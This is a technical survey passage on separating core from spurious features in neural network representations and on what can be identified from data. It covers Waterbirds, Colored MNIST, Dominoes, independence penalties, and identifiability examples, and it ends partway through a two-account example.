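# Separating Core from Spurious Features in Learned Representations: What Can and Cannot Be Identified

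## Core features, spurious features and identifiability

A neural network that learns to classify from labelled examples will use anything in those examples that predicts the label. Some of these features belong to the thing the label names, while others only happen to accompany it in the training data. For example, if a network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. This link is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data but fails for a photograph of a duck in a wood.

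A *core feature* is a property of the input that is related to the label by definition or causally, and stays related to it when conditions change. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it in other data. Researchers also call core features intrinsic, invariant or content features, and spurious features bias or style features.

The standard dataset for the bird task is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of a catalogue of bird photographs and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes of the four resulting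 groups but swap the two kinds of bird. With the labels switched back to match the original construction, the groups are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The 4,555 images in which bird and background agree are *bias-aligned*, and the other 240 are *bias-conflicting*.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction $f(x_i)$ is. Rare cases have little effect on this average. In the Waterbirds training set, a rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the images correctly but gets every bias-conflicting image wrong. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the examples in the average.

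*Worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, reveals the failure. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it fitted all four groups of the training set perfectly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It had presumably memorised the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that covers others like them.

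It helps to divide such a network in two. The *representation* $h(x)$ is the vector of numbers that the network computes from the input $x$, and the *head* $c$ is the final map, usually linear, that turns this vector into a prediction, so that the whole predictor is $c(h(x))$. A network can fail in one place and not the other. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ERM network on their own version of Waterbirds with the same 95% correlation. It reached 73.8% in the worst group on ordinary test images, but 93.7% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network that had seen only grey backgrounds in training. Their explanation is that the representation carried the bird well enough all along, and the head put too much weight on the background. (Their networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which surely helped.)

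### The three test beds

Waterbirds, a dataset used throughout the research on this subject, contains labeling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes, crediting Asgari and colleagues, that three species labeled "waterbird" should be labeled "landbird". Some of the worst-group error on the original version therefore comes from incorrect labels.

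*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, which adds colour to MNIST's small grey images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 start with label 0 and digits 5 to 9 with label 1, and flipping each label with probability 0.25 gives the final label. Each image's colour is set by copying the final label, flipping the copy with a probability that depends on the environment, and using red for 1 and green for 0. An *environment* is a known subset of the data in which the link between the spurious feature, here colour, and the label differs from that in other subsets. The colour-flip probability is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

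The digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time everywhere, while colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. ERM relies on colour because it is the better predictor in training. Arjovsky and colleagues measured ERM's accuracy at 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% of random guessing. The same kind of network, given only grey images, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

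Dominoes images stack one picture on top of another. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) put an MNIST digit above a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Either half is enough to predict the label perfectly, but the networks they trained relied on the digit alone. The data doesn't determine which half a network should use, so calling this a mistake requires a decision from outside the data. Kirichenko and colleagues made that decision by treating the vehicle as core and the digit as spurious. In their version, the vehicle always matches the label, the digit matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, and all four combinations of digit and vehicle are equally common at test. When the digit matched the label in every training image, their network had zero accuracy on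 the worst group, the combination it classified least accurately.

The reason for calling a feature core differs across datasets. In Waterbirds, a feature is core because of what the word "waterbird" means; in Colored MNIST, because of the order of the steps that generate the data; and in Dominoes, because the experimenter chose it.

### What makes a feature core

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, note that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature. They choose the direct causes of the label, because the label's probability given those causes stays the same under any intervention except one on the label itself. Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, propose a related criterion, that features be *sufficient* causes of the label. A dog's face in a picture is enough to determine the label "dog", but grass is not, no matter how often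 dogs stand on it.

The direct-cause definition depends on the input causing the label, which is open to dispute. Wang and Jordan assume that annotators look at the image and then write down the label, which makes the image the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two invented students argue the point. One reports Bernhard Schölkopf's view that in MNIST the writer first has a digit in mind and then produces the strokes. If that is right, no stroke causes the label, and an MNIST image has no core features under this definition. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the question "vexed" for text as well, where a writer may start from the label or a reader may arrive at it.

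Arjovsky and colleagues define the features to keep as those whose link to the label is stable across environments. In their example, a classifier is trained on pictures that show cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly in deserts. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, and a learner should drop it. Formally, they look for a representation on which the same head is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the expected label, given the value of the representation, is the same in every environment.

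One of their small examples shows how the test works. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one environment $\sigma^2$ is 10, and in the other it is 20. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\frac12)$, which changes from about 0.952 to 0.976, so this regression fails the test. Stability alone is not enough, because a predictor that outputs the mean for every input is also stable.

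Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start with a nuisance $Z$ that should not influence the prediction. Here $X(z)$ is the input that would have arisen had $Z$ taken the value $z$ and all else stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if, for all values $z$ and $z'$, $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ with probability one. The core part of the input is then the part that does not change when $Z$ changes. For Waterbirds, one can produce both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ by pasting the same bird onto different backgrounds, but for most text only one of the two is ever observed.

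The three definitions agree on Waterbirds if one accepts that the image causes the label, but they disagree on an example from the same paper. There the task is to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and the nuisance is the reviewer's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers tend to write longer, more detailed reviews, and readers find detail helpful. Detail therefore causes votes, and its link to them is stable wherever readers value it. But detail also changes with sentiment, so a counterfactually invariant predictor cannot use it. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not in general have the best worst-case performance, because it leaves out such information even when it is useful in every domain. A method can therefore isolate the core features by one definition and fail to by another, so any claim that it isolates them needs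 to specify the definition.

### Whether a clean split exists

The review example belongs to a general scheme. Veitch and colleagues divide the input $X$ into parts according to their causal relations with the label $Y$ and the nuisance $Z$:

- $X_Z^{\perp}$, which $Z$ does not influence but which may influence $Y$;
- $X_Y^{\perp}$, which does not influence $Y$ but which $Z$ may influence;
- $X_{Y\wedge Z}$, which $Z$ influences and which in turn influences $Y$.

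Where the label causes the input, the last part is instead the one that both $Y$ and $Z$ influence. Speaking of "the core part" and "the spurious part" tacitly assumes that $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ is empty or at least useless. Veitch and colleagues call the association between $Y$ and $Z$ *purely spurious* in the useless case, where the rest of the input provides no further information about $Y$ given $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$.

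In Waterbirds, the bird and its setting are almost completely separable, because each image was made by pasting a bird onto a background from a different photograph. In an ordinary photograph, the setting can affect which parts of the bird are visible. For example, water hides a swimming bird's feet, which are evidence of what kind of bird it is.

In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, and the label records whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual training data, words like "not" and "never" often appear with contradiction, partly because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences found negation an easy way to produce one. Researchers therefore list negation as a standard spurious feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that it differs in kind from a feature such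 as a director's name in a film review. They compare such features using two quantities from the theory of causation. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature in an example that has both the feature and the label. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither would produce the label. Both are low for the director's name, whereas negation has high necessity and low sufficiency. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about a sum that compounds over time, but if the "not" is removed, the label depends on what replaces it.

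That "not" bears on the label and also depends on the writer's habits, so it can't be classed as only core or only spurious. It falls in $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ whichever way the causation runs. Joshi and colleagues draw the word as a cause of the label, while Veitch and colleagues treat the label as coming first, since the annotators wrote their sentences to fit a label given to them.

Statistical association with the label also cannot settle which features are spurious. *Balanced data* are data in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label, but a feature that is uninformative on its own can still be relevant. Eisenstein shows this with a toy grammar of sentences such as "the pizza was delicious" and "the pizza wasn't disappointing". If half the sentences contain a negation, whatever their sentiment, then neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, although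 changing either one reverses it. Conversely, if the reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing it with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged. The verb and adjective also play symmetrical roles in this model, so neither the statistical criterion nor the causal one justifies calling the negation spurious and the adjective core. The example supports Eisenstein's conclusion that only knowledge of the subject matter can justify that distinction.

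### When the data do not fix the split

With negation, there is no clean split between core and spurious features, and neither more data nor a better algorithm would produce one. Colored MNIST does have a split, because its construction keeps digit and colour separate. But the core feature is not identifiable from the pooled images and labels alone, so an analyst who does not know how the dataset was built or which environment each image came from cannot tell that it is the digit. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any single pool of labelled data.

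Let $\theta$ be a complete account of how the data arose: which hidden features there are, how they are distributed and how they combine into the input. Each account implies a distribution $P_\theta$ of observable data. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in any two accounts that satisfy the stated assumptions and imply the same $P_\theta$. This definition assumes unlimited data, so if two such accounts differ on which features are core, no sample, however large, can show which is correct.

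The smallest example needs two numbers. Let $s_1$ describe the bird and $s_2$ the background, and suppose they are independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

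A rotation preserves distances and areas, so the pair $(u_1,u_2)$ has exactly the same density as the original pair. Whatever the angle, the new coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians. Yet $u_1$ changes when either the bird or the background changes. A coordinate, branch or subspace that changes with both is *mixed*. An analyst who sees only the cloud of points can't tell the mixed pair from the true one by checking that the coordinates are independent, because both pairs pass. Wang and Jordan cite the corresponding result for neural networks, by Locatello and colleagues, that statistical independence between the coordinates of a representation is not enough to recover the underlying features.

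Assumptions about the sources can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the two sources are uniform between −1 and 1 instead of Gaussian. The points then fill a square, and after a 45-degree rotation they fill a diamond, in which $u_2$ must be close to zero when $u_1$ is near its minimum or maximum. The rotated coordinates are no longer independent, so an analyst who knows that the true sources are independent can reject them. The analyst still can't tell which axis comes first or which direction on each axis is positive, so the sources are *identifiable up to* order and sign. Every identifiability result has a qualification like this, and the result's usefulness depends on whether the remaining ambiguities matter for the intended purpose.

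A representation can separate core from spurious features without separating the core features from each other. For example, the same coordinates can encode both a bird's beak and its feet, as long as they do not also encode the background. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) formalizes this idea. A function block-identifies the content $\mathbf{c}$ if the part of its output meant for content equals $\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{c})$ for some invertible function $\mathbf{h}$, and therefore contains "all and only" the information about $\mathbf{c}$. The definition does not constrain the remaining coordinates.

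*Block separation*, one of several properties called separation, requires the representation to consist of two parts, $\phi(\mathbf{c})$ and $\psi(\mathbf{s})$, where $\mathbf{c}$ are the core features, $\mathbf{s}$ are the spurious features, and both functions are invertible. Each part therefore depends on only one kind of feature and preserves all the information about it. In the Gaussian example, the original axes satisfy this property but the 45-degree axes do not.

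Unchanged predictions do not show that a change to the representation is harmless in this sense. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible map $\Psi$ to the representation and undo it in the head, since $c\circ h=(c\circ\Psi^{-1})\circ(\Psi\circ h)$. The predictor stays the same whether $\Psi$ mixes beak features with foot features or bird features with background features.

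Block separation also allows the two blocks to be statistically dependent. Birds and backgrounds are correlated in the Waterbirds training set, so a classifier could guess the background correctly 95% of the time from a block that held only the bird, compared with 74% from always guessing "land". *Leakage* is information about one kind of feature in the part of the representation assigned to the other, beyond what their correlation explains. In this example, only accuracy above 95% would indicate leakage.

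## Five meanings of "separated"

Researchers use the word "separated" for at least five properties of a representation. Suppose a representation has two parts, $z_C$ meant for a core feature $C$ and $z_S$ meant for a spurious feature $S$. One of the five properties, block separation, holds when each part depends only on its own feature and preserves all the information about it. The other four describe how the parts are distributed over a dataset, so they can appear or disappear when the correlation between $C$ and $S$ changes, even if the network stays the same.

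Only some of the five properties imply others. Independent parts are always uncorrelated, and if a part is independent of $S$, no probe can read $S$ from it. Clean parts pass all of these tests when $C$ and $S$ are independent, but usually fail them when $C$ and $S$ are correlated.

### Orthogonal or uncorrelated parts

Often both parts are linear maps of one shared vector $h$, with $z_C=W_Ch$ and $z_S=W_Sh$. The maps are orthogonal if $W_CW_S^\top=0$, meaning every row of one is perpendicular to every row of the other. A training loss can encourage this by including the sum of the squared entries of that product. The parts are uncorrelated if their cross-covariance, $W_C\Sigma W_S^\top$, is zero, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. A loss can also penalise the cross-covariance, estimated from each batch of examples. The two conditions coincide when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix,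 but in general either can hold without the other.

Neither condition rules out mixing: the Gaussian bird and background coordinates, rotated by 45 degrees, satisfy both. When the features are correlated, a covariance penalty can even favour the mixed code. Suppose $C$ and $S$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The clean parts then have covariance 0.8 and fail, while the sum and the difference pass:

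$$\mathrm{Cov}(C+S,\;C-S)=\mathrm{Var}(C)-\mathrm{Var}(S)=0.$$

A lack of orthogonality can also be harmless. If a network stores $C$ along one direction and $S$ along another at 60 degrees to it, two linear maps can still recover both features exactly, although the maps are not orthogonal.

### No linear probe succeeds

A part has this property with respect to a feature $S$ if no linear function $w\cdot z+b$ of the part predicts $S$ with a lower expected loss than the best constant does, under a convex loss such as the logistic or squared loss. One can encourage this by training a linear classifier to predict $S$ from the part while training the encoder to make that classifier fail. Subspace removal is meant to achieve the same thing without changing the encoder.

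A part can pass this test and still contain $S$ in full. Let $a$ be a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independent of the spurious sign $S$, and let the part store $z=(a,\,aS)$. When $S=+1$, the stored pair is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, equally often. When $S=-1$, it is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, again equally often. The mean is $(0,0)$ in both cases, so for any convex loss $\ell$, Jensen's inequality gives

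$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot z+b,\,S)\mid S\big]\;\ge\;\ell\big(\mathbb{E}[w\cdot z+b\mid S],\,S\big)=\ell(b,S).$$

The best linear probe therefore ignores $z$ and outputs a constant. But the product of the two coordinates is $a\cdot aS=a^2S=S$, which returns the spurious sign exactly. (The definition has to refer to loss rather than accuracy, because one can draw a line that puts three of the four points on the correct side. That line is 75% accurate, but minimising a convex loss doesn't lead to it.)

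If $a$ is the core feature, the second coordinate is mixed. Each coordinate alone is also independent of $S$, so even a nonlinear probe cannot predict $S$ from either one alone. A small nonlinear head that receives both can compute the product. Passing the test thus limits what a linear head can do with this part, but not what later nonlinear layers can do.

When $C$ and $S$ are correlated, as birds and backgrounds are in Waterbirds, a probe can predict $S$ from $C$ alone, so even clean parts can fail the test. To prevent this, the encoder would have to discard some of $C$ or store it in a form that the probe cannot use.

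### Statistical independence

The parts are independent if $p(z_C,z_S)=p(z_C)\,p(z_S)$, or equivalently, if their mutual information $I(z_C;z_S)$ is zero. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. A common way to reduce it is to train a discriminator to tell genuine pairs, whose parts come from the same example, from shuffled pairs, whose parts come from different examples. The encoder then learns to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

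Two parts of a representation can be statistically independent even if one of them mixes both features. Suppose $C$ and $S$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Let $z_C=C$ and $z_S=CS$. All four combinations of $z_C$ and $z_S$ are equally likely, so the parts are independent. Together they also preserve all the information about $C$ and $S$, because $z_C z_S=C\cdot CS=S$. But $z_S$ depends on both features, since flipping either one alone flips $z_S$.

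With correlated features, independence conflicts with clean separation. Let $C$ and $S$ be fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Their mutual information is

$$I(C;S)=1-H_2(0.1)\approx 1-0.469=0.531\text{ bits},$$

where $H_2(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a bit that is 1 with probability $p$. Two perfectly separated codes, $z_C=C$ and $z_S=S$, therefore share about 0.53 bits, and a penalty on mutual information treats all of it as a fault.

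*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves that this conflict is general. If $I(C;S)>0$ and $I(z_C;z_S)=0$, then at least one part lacks some of the information about its own feature. Otherwise, $C$ could be computed from $z_C$ and $S$ from $z_S$, so the parts would share at least as much information as the features do.

In the example with 90% agreement, requiring independence removes much of the information about $S$ from $z_S$. Suppose $z_C$ keeps $C$ intact and $z_S$ is independent of $z_C$. Any guess at $S$ that uses only $z_S$ is then independent of $C$ too, so it matches $C$ half the time. Since $S$ differs from $C$ only 10% of the time, the guess can match $S$ at most 60% of the time, compared with 100% for a clean code. An encoder that only has to preserve the input as a whole can instead store $C$ in one part and, in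 the other, a bit recording whether $C$ and $S$ disagree. These parts are exactly independent and together lose no information, but the second mixes $C$ and $S$.

In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025) describe similar problems in methods that learn one representation for what different conditions (such as treatments or species) share and another for what is specific to each condition. They write that common limitations of earlier work include independence assumptions that do not fit how the data were generated and condition-specific representations that become uninformative.

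### What networks learn from correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) ran the largest experiment on this problem, training 4,260 models for *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Of these, 2,880 were variational autoencoders trained without labels. A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it, while an additional loss term pulls the codes towards a distribution with independent coordinates. The team used six versions of the method, each with six hyperparameter settings and five random seeds, on synthetic images whose underlying factors they knew.

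They correlated two factors by making the probability of a combination fall with its distance from a line, following a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$. A smaller $\sigma$ gives a stronger correlation. In one dataset, Shapes3D, the correlated pair was an object's size and the viewing angle. They measured mixing with a score for how hard it is to separate two factors using their codes. For size and angle, the mean score was 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 at $\sigma=0.7$, 0.26 at $\sigma=0.4$ and 0.38 at $\sigma=0.2$. The median for the other pairs of factors stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. The score rose less in the other two datasets for which they report it, from 0.11 to 0.17 in dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 in MPI3D.

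When the correlation was strong, one code typically followed the main line of the band and another followed the direction across it. These trained networks had learned the sum and difference from the covariance example. Among the 180 models trained on Shapes3D at $\sigma=0.2$, even the one with the best overall score on DCI, a common measure of disentanglement, mixed size and angle in two codes. A score averaged over many factors can be high even when the model fails to separate the one pair that matters.

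Träuble and colleagues also explain why training favours mixed codes. A model with clean codes and an independent prior would generate every combination of size and angle, including ones that never occur in the training data, which lowers the likelihood it assigns to that data. They prove, under smoothness assumptions, that a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of correlated data only if its codes are mixed.

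The mixed codes still contained both factors. The model with the best DCI score reconstructed images with combinations of size and angle that had almost zero probability in training, so good reconstruction of unusual combinations isn't evidence of separation. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two mixed codes to the two factors lowered the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor also greatly reduced the mixing.

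Later work has tried to avoid the conflict by dropping the independence term. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) replaces it with a loss that favors factors whose recombinations give valid images. On Shapes3D, its DCI score fell from 0.837 without correlated factors to between 0.798 and 0.806 with one, two or three correlated pairs, a drop smaller than the spread of 0.105 across three seeds without correlation. This is encouraging, but the paper reports overall scores for these tests, and Träuble and colleagues found that such scores can miss the mixing of a single correlated pair.

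### Independence given the label or the core attribute

One can try to remove only the dependence that the correlation does not explain. The parts are conditionally independent given a variable $V$ if $I(z_C;z_S\mid V)=0$, meaning that they are independent among examples with the same value of $V$. The discriminator works as before, but one shuffles parts only between examples with the same $V$. The effect depends on whether $V$ is the label $Y$, the core attribute $C$, the spurious attribute $S$, or several of these in turn.

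Funke and colleagues condition on each feature in turn, requiring both $I(z_C;z_S\mid C)=0$ and $I(z_C;z_S\mid S)=0$. A linear example shows why they use both. Let $C$ and $S$ be correlated Gaussians, with $z_C=\alpha C+\beta S$ and $z_S=\gamma C+\delta S$. When $C$ is fixed, only $S$ varies, so the covariance of the parts is $\beta\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(S\mid C)$. When $S$ is fixed, the covariance is $\alpha\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(C\mid S)$. Both are zero only if $\beta\delta=0$ and $\alpha\gamma=0$. If the map from features to parts is also invertible, each part must depend on exactly one feature, although $z_C$ could depend on $S$ and $z_S$ on $C$. A supervised loss that trains each part to predict its own feature rules out this swap.

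Requiring independence conditional on the core attribute alone is a much weaker condition. If $z_C=C$, then $z_C$ is constant once $C$ is fixed, so it is independent of anything. The code $(C,\,CS)$ therefore satisfies this condition, and so does a code whose spurious part contains complete copies of both features.

Funke and colleagues tested three losses: a supervised loss alone, the same loss with an independence penalty, and the same loss with their conditional penalty. In a linear regression with two noisy observations, they trained at a correlation of 0.8 and tested at zero. With the supervised loss alone, the explained variance fell from 91.9% to 87.6%, because the estimate of each feature also used the observation of the other to compensate for noise. With full independence, it was only 69.8% in training and 65.0% at test. With conditional independence, it was 90.9% in both. (The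 paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its percentages match a variance of 0.1.)

They then used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and selected images so that the attributes "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8. The error rates below are for new images with the same correlation.

| Training loss | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
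|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss alone | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| With independence penalty | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| With conditional penalty | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

The independence penalty moved much of the error from the rare combinations to the common ones, as one would expect if the encoder had damaged its codes to make them independent. The conditional penalty did better overall but did not fully separate the factors. Funke and colleagues say a model has not separated two factors if it predicts one badly for certain values of the other, and by that standard the gap between 25% and 9% error still indicates mixing. Their encoder was also small, with three layers of 50 hidden units.

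### When conditioning on the label works

In many datasets, the label is the only available attribute. Whether conditioning on it fixes the problem in the example of the two bits depends on how the spurious feature became correlated with the core feature.

Suppose the spurious feature comes from the label, as colour does in Colored MNIST. The random colour flips are independent of the digit's shape, so digit and colour are independent among images with the same final label. Then $I(C;S\mid Y)=0$, and clean parts pass, though they would fail without conditioning on the label.

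Now suppose the spurious feature depends on the core feature directly. Let $S$ agree with $C$ 90% of the time as before, and let $Y$ be an annotator's imperfect reading of $C$, correct 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to $S$. Then $S$ agrees with $Y$ in $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=70\%$ of cases, and

$$I(C;S\mid Y)=H_2(0.3)-H_2(0.1)\approx0.881-0.469=0.412\text{ bits}.$$

Conditioning on the label removes only 0.12 of the 0.53 bits, and a penalty on the rest still forces the encoder to damage one of the codes. If the annotator never made a mistake, $Y$ would equal $C$ and conditioning would remove all 0.53 bits. So conditioning works when all the dependence between the two features passes through the label.

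Labels can also be too coarse. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, study cases in which subtypes within one label value are correlated with the other attribute. For example, "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and people differ in how often they do each. In one of the paper's tests, the label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the other attribute was its colour. Hu and Chen describe two odd digits, 3 and 9, one with the first colour 90% of the time and the other with it 10% of the time. If the two digits are equally common, this is the example of the two bits again, inside a single label value, and digit and colour still share 0.53 bits of information after conditioning on "odd".

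Hu and Chen trained networks on such data and tested them with the correlations reversed. With ordinary supervised training, the networks predicted odd or even with 79.2% accuracy. Adding Funke and colleagues' penalty, conditioned on the given attributes, lowered this to 58.5%, barely better than the 56.9% of a method that minimises mutual information without conditioning. The conditional penalty reduced the information the parts shared from 0.406 to 0.237, so the representation would look better if judged by independence alone, but the error in recovering the attributes from the parts rose from 0.119 to 0.350.

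To fix this, they find the subtypes by clustering the core part during training and condition on the clusters instead, which raised accuracy to 85.2%. Clustering only once, before this stage of training, gave 79.0%, no better than ordinary training, even though that version was given the correct number of subtypes. Conditioning on the coarse attributes did help on data from faulty machine bearings, where Hu and Chen did not add the correlations themselves, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 78.8%.

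Even when clean parts pass the conditional test, mixed parts may also pass. Suppose that within each class, $C$ and $S$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and only their means differ between classes. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that are also independent within each class, but each coordinate mixes $C$ and $S$. So conditioning on the label can keep the penalty from damaging a clean code without helping the encoder find one.

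### Block separation and its two halves

Block separation is defined by what each part depends on, regardless of how often combinations of features occur. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, formalise it with a *decomposable map* from the true factors to the learned parts, in which each part is a function of its own group of factors and no factor belongs to two groups. They characterise factors by how they act on the observed data, so the definition does not change when some combinations become rarer. Researchers who can edit the input can check this dependence directly. For example, Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replace either the digit or the vehicle in a Dominoes image with one from another image and record how much each coordinate changes.

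Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide the requirement into two. They consider a decoder $g$ that turns the two parts back into an input, together with exact measurements $m_C$ and $m_S$ of the core and spurious features in that input. The core part is *consistent* with the core feature if redrawing the other part never changes that feature:

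$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|m_C(g(z_C,z_S))-m_C(g(z_C,z_S'))\big\|^2=0,$$

where $z_S$ and $z_S'$ are independent draws from $p(z_S\mid z_C)$. The core part is *restricted* to the core feature if redrawing the core part never changes the spurious feature:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|m_S(g(z_C,z_S))-m_S(g(z_C',z_S))\big\|^2=0,$$

where $z_C$ and $z_C'$ are independent draws from $p(z_C\mid z_S)$. Consistency means that $z_C$ alone determines the core feature, and restrictiveness means that $z_S$ alone determines the spurious one. Under the assumptions of Shu and colleagues, which include that the decoder reproduces the data distribution and that every factor can be recovered exactly from the input, the two together give block separation.

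Two codes made from signs show that neither consistency nor restrictiveness implies the other. First, let $z_C=C$ and $z_S=CS$. Changing $z_S$ doesn't affect the core feature, so the code is consistent. But the spurious feature is $z_C\cdot z_S$, so changing $z_C$ flips it, and the code is not restricted. Next, let $z_C=CS$ and $z_S=S$. Changing $z_C$ doesn't affect the spurious feature, so this code is restricted. But the core feature is now $z_C\cdot z_S$, so changing $z_S$ flips it, and the code is not consistent.

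Both definitions redraw one part from its distribution given the other, so they tolerate correlation between the features. In the two-bit example, the clean code passes both tests even though its parts share 0.53 bits of information, and the 10% of examples in which the bits disagree are enough to reveal a mixed code. If the bits always agreed, redrawing would never produce a new combination, and the tests could not detect mixing.

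Shu and colleagues prove that if a generative model reproduces the joint distribution of inputs and core labels, with $z_C$ in place of the labels, then its core part is consistent. They also prove that the same supervision does not guarantee restrictiveness. For example, the first part of the code $(C,\,CS)$ matches the core label perfectly but is not restrictive.

In practice the two properties often occur together. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, each with supervision aimed at only one of the properties for a single factor, and found a strong correlation between the two scores. Since the supervision did not guarantee this correlation, they attribute it to the architecture and training method. They suspect that it has led many researchers to believe that labels for one factor are enough to separate that factor. However, in a public library of more than ten thousand trained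 models, they found some that scored high on one property and low on the other.

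## One labelled dataset cannot say which feature is core

All five properties apply only once someone has decided which feature to call $C$ and which to call $S$. Lin and colleagues prove that a learner cannot work this out from inputs and labels alone.

They assume that the examples come from several environments and were pooled without a record of which came from where. In every environment, the same rule produces the label from the core features and independent noise, but the link between the spurious features and the label may vary. The input preserves all the information in both kinds of feature. If two accounts of how the data arose fit these assumptions and imply the same pooled distribution but have different core features, the core features cannot be identified from the pool, and any learner will fail to isolate them under at least one of the accounts.

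### Two accounts of the same data

Lin and colleagues give an example with two binary features. Let $X_1$ be the shape of a digit (low or high) and $X_2$ its colour. In the pooled data, the label $Y$ is 0 or 1 equally often. The shape matches the label 75% of the time, and the colour matches it 85% of the time.

In the first account, shape is core. Shape, $X_1$, takes each of its two values with probability 0.5. The label is generated from shape and equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75. The colour is then generated from the label and equals it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, which averages to 0.85 because the environments are equally large. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST this way.

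In the second account, colour is core. A fair coin determines $X_2$, and the label copies it with probability 0.85. The shape then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, for an average of 0.75.

In both accounts, whether one feature matches the label is independent of whether the other does, so the joint probabilities are simple products:

| Features that match the label | If shape is core | If colour is core |
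|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 | 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 | 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 |

Each row splits equally between the two label values, so the joint distribution of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ is the same in both accounts.

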